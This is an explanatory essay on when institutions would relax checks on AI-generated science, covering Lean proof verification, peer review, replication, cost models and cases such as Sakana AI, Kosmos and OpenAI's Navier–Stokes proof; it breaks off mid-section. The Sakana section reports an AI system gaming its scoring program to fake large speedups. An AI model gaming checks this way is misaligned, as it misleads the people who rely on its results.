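# Which institutions would first stop checking AI-generated science

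## What checking a scientific finding involves, and when skipping it pays

Verification in science is any test that could show a finding to be wrong before someone relies on it. Examples include a referee reading a paper, a laboratory repeating an experiment, and a program checking a proof step by step. Universities, journals and funders built their procedures on the assumptions that a result takes a long time to produce and that its author has already checked it, but AI systems have undermined both.

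In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents (AI models that use tools and work in a loop) a topic or a whole field and told them to make correct and useful progress, without supplying any ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers think would take them months to review. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. They also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among the respondents for whom AI saves time, 46% spend over a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

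Every institution that uses AI-generated science has to decide how much checking to keep before it publishes a finding, builds on it, sells it or acts on it. Which institutions would drop checks first depends on how much time and money the checks take, what errors they catch, and who bears the consequences when an error gets through.

### What the main checks catch and miss

The strictest check exists only in mathematics and parts of computer science. A formal proof is a mathematical proof written so that a program can check every step. Lean is the program mathematicians have adopted most widely, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A user first states the theorem in Lean's language, usually with definitions from a shared library called Mathlib. The user or an AI system then writes the proof, using automated routines to fill in small steps. Lean expands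 this into a fully detailed argument and passes it to the kernel, a piece of code that checks each step against the axioms and rules of the logic. If the automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, so nobody has to trust the automation.

Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof step, and if the gap is in an imported file, the editor still shows its usual check marks. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore describes further checks. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes gaps and extra assumptions. Another tool replays the stored proof through the kernel. For high-risk cases, a program called comparator builds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves the exact statement a trusted person wrote beforehand. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated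 proofs in the same class as malicious ones.

No tool on this list can establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. The kernel "only checks proofs, not statements", in the words of *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from that leading journal into Lean by hand, and reviewed each translation. AI models then audited the set and found mistakes in the translations for 11 of the 50 papers. In seven more papers, they found that the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

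A valid Lean proof also leaves the accompanying written proof unchecked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The statement is true, but the argument factored the polynomial incorrectly. When they asked for a Lean version, the chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors. They also found mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where one written estimate is stronger than its Lean counterpart. The theorem still holds in such a case, but a mathematician who borrows an intermediate step from the written paper can't rely on the Lean proof to show that the step is correct.

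The kernel has bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The argument exploited a kernel fault. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that this fault could let through any theorem, even under comparator. According to the account that skybrian reposted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the argument also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated fault. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Passing both checkers took two separate faults, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof, so misstated theorems look like the more common danger.

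Most software gets a weaker check. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it doesn't check any other inputs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives the example of the compression library zlib, which an AI system translated into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI system then proved the code correct for every possible input. *Who Watches the Watchers* (kirancodes.me) reports that an automated tester still found a memory error in the Lean software that the program runs on and a flaw in the routine that reads archive files. A proof covers only the code and properties that its author formalized, and a running program also depends on things outside the proof.

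Outside mathematics and software, the usual check is expert reading, which misses many errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* recounts an experiment in which a journal gave 607 reviewers three reports of clinical trials with nine major errors deliberately added. The reviewers found 2.6 on average. Reading also takes time. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers a trial of reviewer training at the *British Medical Journal* in which reviewers spent nearly two hours on a manuscript. Long mathematical arguments take far more effort to check, and *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out that sometimes only a few experts in the world can follow the details. Many mistakes survive into print. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker over 2,500 published papers in AI research and counted an average of 4.66 mistakes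 in each, ranging from wrong formulas to faulty cross-references.

AI systems can now do some of this reading for pennies. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers between March and June 2026. The best caught 71, at about four cents per error, and the worst caught 30. Together, the eleven caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the study had reported all its measures. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found a similar spread in astrophysics and machine learning. The two strongest systems detected between 61% and 81% of planted errors, while two freely downloadable reviewers detected under 3%. A good AI reviewer therefore catches a larger share of planted errors than the journal's human reviewers did, though the papers and the errors were different.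 Litvak did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones.

Reading a paper rarely reveals that a result came from luck or from an undocumented choice in the data, so someone has to do the work again to find out. The easier way is to rerun the original calculations. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles from the final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data, because the original cleaning and exclusions were hard to reconstruct. AI has made it possible to run this check in bulk. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, reran the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices.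 These discrepancies had passed peer review, though they don't necessarily overturn the articles' conclusions.

Repeating the experiment with new evidence is slower and harder to interpret. In *Nature*, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports repetitions of findings from 164 papers, of which 49.3% held up by the usual statistical test. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of defining success. A failed repetition may mean the original was wrong, or that the repetition was flawed or differed in an important way. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, concludes that one original study and one repetition often provide too little information to settle the matter. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, set out to repeat 193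 experiments but managed only 50, partly because the original papers had left out so much.

In medicine the last check is the clinical trial, which tests a treatment on patients. In the strongest trials, researchers assign people at random to the treatment or to a comparison, conceal the next assignment from the staff who enrol them, and follow both groups. Developers usually run small trials first to check safety and dose, then large ones to see whether the treatment works. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory research to a diagnostic machine that selects candidates for these trials, and judge that it currently selects many findings that other laboratories cannot reproduce. Trials are meant to stop such candidates, but even a large trial can miss a harm that is too rare to show up among its participants or too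 slow to appear before follow-up ends.

A check's cost alone is a poor guide to its value. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) calculates an effective cost by dividing the cost of a check, c, by its decisiveness, κ, a number between 0 and 1. A hard proof may cost 10 units to check and settle the question (κ = 1), for an effective cost of 10. A simulation that costs 4 but captures little of the real mechanism (κ = 0.25) has an effective cost of 16. The model also shows how checking can decline without anyone deciding to do less of it. Pressure is the number of claims per month times the effective cost of each, divided by the community's capacity for checking. Once pressure exceeds 1, the share of claims that get a real check is 1 divided by the pressure. If claims double in a field that was just keeping up, half of them go without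 a real check.

### Four ways of relaxing a check

An institution can relax verification without abandoning it altogether. It can skip a check, for instance by releasing a program that nobody has tested. It can postpone the check until after it relies on the finding, as a company does when it announces a proof and leaves experts to read it afterwards. It can narrow the check, perhaps to one result in ten, or to the headline theorem and none of the steps. Or it can replace the check with a weaker one, such as an AI reviewer instead of a human, or a blood test instead of a count of who fell ill.

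Replacement is the hardest of these to judge from outside because something that looks like a check still takes place. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. Litvak's results only partly support this. Pooling raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, so the systems' blind spots overlap only partially, but the remaining errors were all of one kind.

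The harm from postponing a check depends on what happens in the meantime. Announcing a finding exposes the institution to embarrassment and takes up other people's time, but the institution can withdraw the announcement, and publicity may lead outsiders to check the finding for free. If it acts on the finding, it cannot undo an action such as an injection or a military strike. The distinction is imperfect, since other people may act on a finding that the institution has only announced. The harm also depends on the feedback delay, which is the time between relying on a wrong finding and learning that it is wrong. This may be minutes for a program that crashes and years for a drug whose side effects appear slowly.

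### The institutions that decide

Five kinds of institution face this choice, with different things to gain and lose.

- **Startups** live on investors' money and need a striking result before it runs out. They have little reputation or revenue to lose, though one exposed failure can finish them.
- **Established companies** have products, customers and a reputation that an error can damage, and often the lawyers and regulators that come with them. Some large AI companies have the customers of this group and the investors of a startup.
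- **Academic labs** compete for priority, publications and grants. They leave much of the checking to journals, which are short of reviewers.
- **Military programmes** develop and field systems for armed forces. They fear falling behind an adversary, and secrecy can keep their mistakes from outsiders.
- **National governments** fund research, approve products and base policy on findings. The public bears most of the harm from their errors, and may answer at an election.

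### When skipping pays

Comparing the expected gains and losses from skipping a check helps rank these institutions. The comparison here is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from a published study. Let G be what an institution gains by skipping a check on one finding, including the time and money saved and perhaps credit for being first. Let p be the chance that the finding is wrong, k the share of errors that the check would catch, and L the institution's loss when an error gets through, in the same units as G.

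Without the check, the expected loss from errors is p × L. With it, errors still slip past in a share 1 − k of cases, so the expected loss is p × (1 − k) × L. The difference, p × k × L, is what the check is worth. Skipping pays when

G > p × k × L, or equivalently p < G / (k × L).

The right-hand side of the second form is the break-even error rate. The institution gains by skipping the check if the share of wrong findings is below this rate. With G = 2, k = 0.8 and L = 20, the rate is 2/16, or 12.5%. For an institution with twice as much to lose (L = 40), it is 6.25%.

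L has two parts: the harm that the institution itself bears, and the penalty if someone exposes the error and traces it back to the institution. Suppose the direct harm is 10 and the penalty is 40. If the chance of exposure is one in four, L is 10 + 10 = 20. If the chance is three in four, L is 10 + 30 = 40, and the break-even rate halves although the error does the same damage. Harm to other people enters L only through the penalty. Secrecy lowers the chance of exposure, and so can a long feedback delay, because the error may be hard to trace by then.

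G is largest where checking a result is expensive compared with producing it. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, AI saves money even if staff review everything when a check costs much less than the work, but not when it costs nearly as much as making the decision. In the second case, an institution can save money only by cutting the check.

The break-even rate also depends on the share of errors the check catches. If reading catches only 2.6 errors in 9, k is about 0.29 and the break-even rate in the first example rises to about 35%, because an institution loses little by giving up a poor check. Replacing a check is tempting for the same reason. If an institution swaps a check that catches 80% of errors for one that catches 70%, close to the rate of Litvak's best system, it misses only another 10% of errors. With L = 20, catching those would be worth 2p, which can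 never exceed a saving of 2, so the swap is worthwhile however often the AI is wrong.

As AI makes fewer errors, p falls and institutions cross their thresholds one after another. If their checks are equally good, those with the highest G relative to L cross first. The first mover is the first institution in a field to relax a check that its rivals still apply, and its choice may change G and L for the rest. Improvements in AI can therefore make an institution's findings less reliable for the people who use them. At an error rate of 15%, the institution with L = 20 still checks, and 3% of the findings it accepts are wrong. At 12%, it stops checking, so 12% of the findings it accepts are wrong, four times the earlier share.

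Catalini and colleagues reach a related result with a much larger model. In it, the cost of automating work falls quickly, but the cost of verifying that work stays high because verification takes human time and feedback is slow. Deploying unverified systems then becomes "privately rational", and much of the harm falls on others.

The comparison leaves out at least two things that push towards too little checking. First, it treats p as known, but an institution has to check findings to learn p. *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows that auditing gets harder as errors get rarer. Even in a simple count, an auditor who examines 100 findings from an AI system with a 3% error rate will find no errors about one time in twenty. An institution that has stopped checking has no such sample. Second, the comparison ignores overconfidence, which raises the error rate at which an institution stops checking.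 In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model of how workers check AI output, people who trust the AI too much stop checking at error rates where they should continue. An institution that believes errors are half as common as they are would stop at a true rate of 25% instead of 12.5%.

The comparison also treats the institution as one person, but the person who decides how carefully to check may not be the one who bears the loss from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) therefore models a worker and an employer with separate payoffs. A project leader might collect the whole gain of 2, as a bonus or promotion, but bear only a quarter of the loss of 20, perhaps having changed jobs before the error is found. That leader does better by skipping the check as long as fewer than half of the findings are wrong.

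## Startups: Sakana AI's withdrawn speed claims and the case for early checking

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", a system to write faster code for the graphics chips that do most of the computing behind AI. Developers normally run these chips through PyTorch, a free library of ready-made routines, because few people have the skill to write better ones by hand in CUDA, the chipmaker Nvidia's programming platform. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, described it as the first comprehensive system for automating that work. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), they reported routines 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Even a fraction of that gain would save AI companies a great deal of money.

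The system used language models, most of them from other companies, to translate PyTorch code into CUDA and then write faster versions over many rounds. It kept the best versions and combined pieces of them. A program scored each version by comparing its output with PyTorch's and measuring how long it took to run.

Outsiders soon checked some of the results. One, who posts on X as main_horse, challenged the claimed speeds, and the AI system turned out to have found ways to cheat the scoring program. Sakana had also missed a warning sign in its own data. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* quotes the AI researcher Lucas Beyer, who pointed out that the company had run its speed test twice "with wildly different results".

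Sakana responded on 21 February in a statement preserved on Scrapbox's page *AI CUDA Engineer*. It acknowledged that the system had exploited flaws in the scoring program, some of which let code bypass the accuracy test. The company apologised for "our oversight", said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised to revise the paper and its results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* now carries the apology above the original article, which had repeated the company's claim.

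Sakana tested its code, but no one examined the winning programs closely enough. That check matters more in an AI search than in ordinary programming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of 30,000 programs exploit a flaw in the scoring and so appear to run 100 times faster than they do. Those 300 programs would fill the top of the ranking, which is where a company finds the results it announces. Nearly all the announced results would then be wrong, even though 99% of the programs were scored correctly. Reading the ten fastest programs would have taken little effort and exposed the problem, so overconfidence is a likelier explanation than a calculated gamble.

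The corrected claim is much more modest. In September 2025 Sakana AI published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which describes programs that passed the tests of KernelBench, a public set of tasks, with "fake speedups of 50-120x". That range overlaps the upper part of the original claim. The abstract has replaced the February announcement on the company's project page. In it, the company claims only that the new programs outperform PyTorch's in practical applications, without saying by how much.

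The paper also introduces a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests programs under more varied conditions and covers the forward pass, in which a model produces an answer, and the backward pass, which developers need for training. Sakana's revised system uses language models to screen out incorrect programs before the hardware test.

A year later, other researchers were still dealing with the original results. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own system with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 programs. The researchers couldn't rely on the archive's rankings, so for each of 59 problems they took the fastest program marked correct, reviewed it for cheating, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed.

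The mistake mainly hurt Sakana's reputation. In a Japanese post also preserved on Scrapbox, the AI researcher Shane Gu wrote that a company unable to do basic evaluation had little hope of building products. But the damage was survivable. The next month, the company was in the news again for an AI-written paper that had passed peer review (EMEA Tribune, *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*).

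### Why a startup might announce first

If a startup has money for one more year, a three-month check uses a quarter of the time it has left. An established company with steady revenue loses only three months.

A startup also cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a wrong finding would do 100 units of damage, skipping the check saves 2, and the check would catch 80% of errors. An established company that can pay the full 100 gains by skipping only if fewer than 2.5% of such findings are wrong. A startup worth 20 can lose only 20, so it gains if fewer than 12.5% are wrong. If it has nearly run out of money and is worth 5, the threshold is 50%. Customers, creditors or patients bear the rest of the damage.

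The gains from success have no such limit. One striking result can bring in the next round of investment and multiply the company's value, so a startup has more to gain by announcing early. A private company can also usually withhold its evidence, which makes a wrong result less likely to be exposed.

### Health startups that published little

Theranos, a blood-testing startup, is the best-known example of a company that kept its evidence private. In *Stealth research*, the Stanford professor John Ioannidis (2015) observed that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune*, *Forbes* and several other outlets had covered the company's technology, but the peer-reviewed medical literature had not. When he searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, on 5 January 2015, he found only two articles by Theranos employees, both unrelated to the technology. His article appeared months before *The Wall Street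 Journal* accused the company of fraud (MedCity News, 2019).

In 2019 Ioana Cristea, Eli Cahan and Ioannidis looked for the same pattern among 47 health "unicorns", startups once valued at more than $1 billion. Eighteen were still private unicorns, and the other 29 had "exited", typically by going public or being bought. The counts below come from MedCity News and MedTech Dive.

| | Current unicorns | Exited unicorns |
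|---|---|---|
| Companies | 18 | 29 |
| Companies with no highly cited paper | 10 | 12 |
| Papers in PubMed | 425 | 413 |
| Highly cited papers | 34 | 47 |

Of the papers from current unicorns, 8% were highly cited, compared with 11% of those from exited unicorns. Nearly half of the published studies came from two companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare startups should participate in peer-review, not 'stealth research,' researchers say*. Investors didn't seem to mind low output. Lifeboat Foundation's *Investors bet billions on health-care start-ups with paltry publication records* reports that the study found no correlation between a company's valuation and the number of papers it had published.

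These numbers don't establish that startups check their findings less than other companies do. The sample included no long-established firms, and a company may test its product carefully without publishing the results. Citations take years to accumulate, which counts against young companies. Some of the firms also had little laboratory science to publish, such as Oscar Health, a health insurer that Muoio lists among the worst offenders in *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data*. The study does support the narrower claim that a health startup could reach a billion-dollar valuation without showing outsiders much evidence, so investors were not forcing it to.

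### A startup that waited

Physical Superintelligence (PSI) made the opposite choice. On 6 November 2026 it announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a well-known open problem about the limits of quantum computers. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

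The conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about long strings of random bits. If a quantum computer reads the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit measures how much that polynomial changes, on average, when the bit flips. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, some bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of the degree d. PSI's proof gives a bound of roughly 1/d⁶.

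An ordinary computer can then simulate the quantum one by reading an influential bit, simplifying the polynomial accordingly, and repeating until the polynomial is nearly constant. For most strings, this takes only polynomially more reads than the quantum computer needs, so no exponential advantage is possible.

After Lean accepted the proof, PSI waited to announce the result while four complexity theorists who had settled a special case in August read the proof, sent comments and started on a shorter exposition. PSI quotes them calling it "a huge result". Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that the company told him several weeks before the announcement and asked him to keep it secret. He had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. He had reason to be careful, since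 he had blogged in 2019 about an earlier attempt that turned out to be fallacious.

While PSI was still showing its proof to experts, a larger company might have published one first. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results in October, not all with Lean certificates and almost none understood by any human. He was surprised that this conjecture was not among them.

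An unknown startup may still do better by checking a proof before announcing it, because few people will believe it otherwise. Suppose a correct proof is worth 10 to a company if experts accept it, and checking it first reduces that value by 1. If experts give the startup's unchecked proof a 20% chance of being right, the startup gets 2 by announcing at once and 9 by checking first. It loses 7 by skipping the check, even if its proofs are never wrong. A famous laboratory whose unchecked proofs people trust 95% of the time gets 9.5 by announcing at once and 9 by checking first, so in this example the startup has more reason to check.

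The argument holds only if the audience withholds credit until someone has checked the result. Mathematicians have often seen plausible proofs fail, and they can ask for a Lean certificate. But the investors in the health study put in money without published evidence, and some of the press repeated Sakana's numbers before anyone outside the company had tested them. PSI is also only one case, and its main check was unusually inexpensive. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can verify a candidate at negligible cost as soon as it appears, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

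### Who checks a report that a startup sells

Edison Scientific, a company spun out of the research organisation FutureHouse, works on the expensive side of that divide. In November 2025 it began selling runs of Kosmos, an AI system that analyses scientific data, at $200 each. A customer supplies a dataset and a research objective. Kosmos then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and revising its hypotheses. On average, it reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code. Its final report links each statement to the code or paper behind it.

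Edison published an error rate along with its product, which is more than many startups do. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to test 102 statements from three reports, either by doing their own analysis or by searching the literature. The scientists, who could not see the code or source that Kosmos had used, judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis and 82.1% for claims from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that interpreted the two together.

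The sample was small. The last percentage is 11 statements out of 19, and sampling error alone gives the overall figure a plausible range of roughly 72% to 87%. The company also chose the three reports, which it describes as representative.

Rodriques and Hinks (2025) present the result more favourably in their launch post, *Kosmos*, where they write that 79.4% of the system's "conclusions" are accurate. Most readers would expect a research report's conclusions to be its interpretations, and fewer than three in five of those were accurate. Rodriques and Hinks do warn customers that Kosmos often goes down "rabbit holes" and pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

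Edison's later publications don't give a comparable figure. Edison Scientific's undated *FAQ* puts expert agreement with its agents' data analysis above 75%. In May 2026 the company announced a rebuilt Kosmos. Rodriques (2026), in *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, says Edison validated it by reproducing key stages in a cancer drug's development, up to a mid-stage clinical trial, but gives no percentage.

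The company has since published a benchmark for AI agents in general. In *BixBench3*, Koch (2026) had 13 models redo the computations of 20 published biology studies, following a set plan. In August the best model reproduced 48% of the requested outputs on average. By late November the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had reached 52%, according to Edison Scientific's leaderboard (2026), which does not list Kosmos. These scores are not an update of the 79.4%, because an agent that stops before finishing an analysis loses points on the benchmark without claiming anything false.

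Mitchener and colleagues write that an average report contains three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims. At the published error rate, some 15 to 20 of those 75 to 100 claims would be wrong, and nothing in the report marks which ones. The links make each claim easier to trace, but the customer still needs someone to follow them and judge the reasoning. Mitchener and colleagues concede that this takes a great deal of expert time and that no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

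Edison estimates that each discovery rests on eight or nine runs by its agents, and it assumes that a scientist needs two hours for one data analysis. If all the runs were data analyses, redoing them for a whole report would take 48 to 72 hours. That is far less than the six months of work that early users thought a Kosmos run had saved them, but it is a lot of checking for a $200 purchase, and a customer who buys several reports a week could not keep up.

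Some checks are much quicker than redoing the research. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three hypotheses Kosmos had produced about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They compared the genes Kosmos had singled out with thousands of randomly chosen ones.

- Kosmos proposed that the activity of certain DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly a cell line reacts to radiation. The evidence came from four cell lines, and 76% of random gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong. The auditors rejected the hypothesis.
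- It named two genes as predictors of the response in breast cancer cells. One did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, beat all but 0.4% of them, and the auditors counted it as a real discovery.
- It proposed a set of 12 genes to predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment. The set ranked patients better than most random sets did, but the difference in risk that it found was unremarkable. The auditors called this one uncertain.

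Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, and the audit reused the data Kosmos had analysed. The audit does show that a customer with statistical training can catch a bad finding with a simple comparison. The three hypotheses are all well written and look equally convincing to a customer without that training.

Edison collects its fee whether or not the findings hold up, so the buyer is left with most of the checking and most of the loss from a missed error. The drug maker Incyte, for example, which agreed in May 2026 to use Kosmos in its research, has scientists who can test a proposed drug target before the company spends years on it, but a small academic group may have nobody to spare for such checks.

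Edison may soon bear more of the loss itself. In June 2026 Edison Scientific (2026) announced a partnership with the investment firm Population Health Partners to create new biotechnology companies using Kosmos. If Edison owns part of those companies, it will lose money as well as reputation when a finding is wrong, so it will have the same reason as its customers to check Kosmos's findings.

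## Mathematics: AI companies announce proofs before people have read them

A company that believes it has proved a theorem can use a program such as Lean to check every step. Drug makers have no such test for a new compound, so AI companies have less excuse than most institutions for announcing a wrong result. Mathematicians criticized two OpenAI announcements, made eleven months apart, for different reasons, and Lean could not have prevented either dispute.

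The first involved solutions that had already been published. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had publicised the same search, conceded that the model had only found solutions in the literature.

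The false claim was that the solutions were new, which a proof checker can't test. Nobody complained that they were wrong. Asking Bloom would have taken one email, so OpenAI's staff saved almost no effort by skipping that check. As with Sakana's speed tests, carelessness explains the episode better than a calculated choice. The company suffered little beyond ridicule, because the one person who could expose the mistake saw it almost at once.

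### A proof in 88 hours and a check in 17

The second announcement came on 8 September 2026 and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law, with acceleration on the left and forces on the right. The second means the fluid doesn't compress. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

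An OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the start of the work to 1 September, when the company's staff heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after one group solved a related problem. About 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

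The rumours went back to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who was working with him privately. With help from several AI models, including OpenAI's, they had proved that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid, can blow up when a smooth force acts on the fluid. They had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August and meant to spend longer on a version that people could read. After learning that word of their progress had reached OpenAI, they published three results with Lean files just before midnight on 7 September. Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster's apology for one of the papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". The pair did not publish another proof, for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, which they had not yet verified.

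Buckmaster has also accused OpenAI of taking up the pair's approach after hearing about it. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck denied this at a press briefing and said the company had not used the pair's prompts, models or proof. OpenAI concedes that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products may have helped improve its models, which it thinks unlikely but cannot rule out. Running the Lean files won't settle the dispute because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, the answer lies in a training process nobody outside the company can inspect.

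Reporters heard about OpenAI's proof before any outsider could check it. On the evening of 8 September, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the company's press call with the files that Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted for anyone to run. OpenAI shared its written proof and Lean files within hours. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), a blog post dated the same day, quotes from the page where the company shared them. According to OpenAI's guide, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the files come with instructions for running comparator, the stricter checking program.

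Both teams felt pressure from each other, so they kept the machine check on what they published but did not wait for people to read it. They chose this because a company runs little risk of losing a race by waiting 17 hours for Lean to check a proof, but may well lose by waiting weeks for specialists to read it.

Until recently, checking a proof by machine was slower than having people read it. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person. The estimate relies on his guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort to formalise as a page of a textbook. He also compares human working hours with the elapsed time of an AI system that may have run many copies at once. But even if his estimate is a hundred times too high,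 formalising the paper by hand would have taken one person more than half a year.

### Who read the proof afterwards

OpenAI's account mentions no outside mathematician who read the proof before the announcement. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that nobody had published a refereed check four days after the announcement.

Some mathematicians began to build on the theorem before the end of the month. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) uses it to prove that, for some ways of measuring the size of a force, a tiny change in the force is enough to make a smooth flow break down. The proof takes any smooth flow, alters it so that the fluid is still in one small region, and inserts a shrunken copy of OpenAI's solution there, so it would fail if OpenAI's theorem were wrong.

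Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol were more guarded in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026). They write that they "do not claim to have verified" the construction, and they list every statement they rely on from OpenAI's paper.

They had good reason to keep such a list. According to OpenAI's guide, the two Navier–Stokes theorems in the Lean files prove that, for some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no well-behaved solution lasts for all time. The written paper contains much more, including the detailed estimates that Constantin and his colleagues needed of how the flow behaves as it blows up. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen had found at least one written estimate that is stronger than its Lean counterpart. The density argument also needs a solution that stays within a bounded region, which the paper's main theorem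 provides. The Lean files may well contain such a solution as an intermediate step, but someone has to read them to confirm this.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai reworked the whole argument for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) appeared in September. It covers the first half and adds a simplified model to explain the centre of the flow. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) appeared in November and covers the second half. Lei and Ren shortened some of OpenAI's steps, for instance by working out the pressure once per round of corrections instead of several times, but their version still runs to more than 280 pages.

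Specialists therefore waited about two months after the announcement for a complete account they could follow. OpenAI got its publicity on the first day. Two university mathematicians did much of the reading afterwards, and in both papers they claim no original mathematical contribution.

### Whether OpenAI proved what mathematicians wanted

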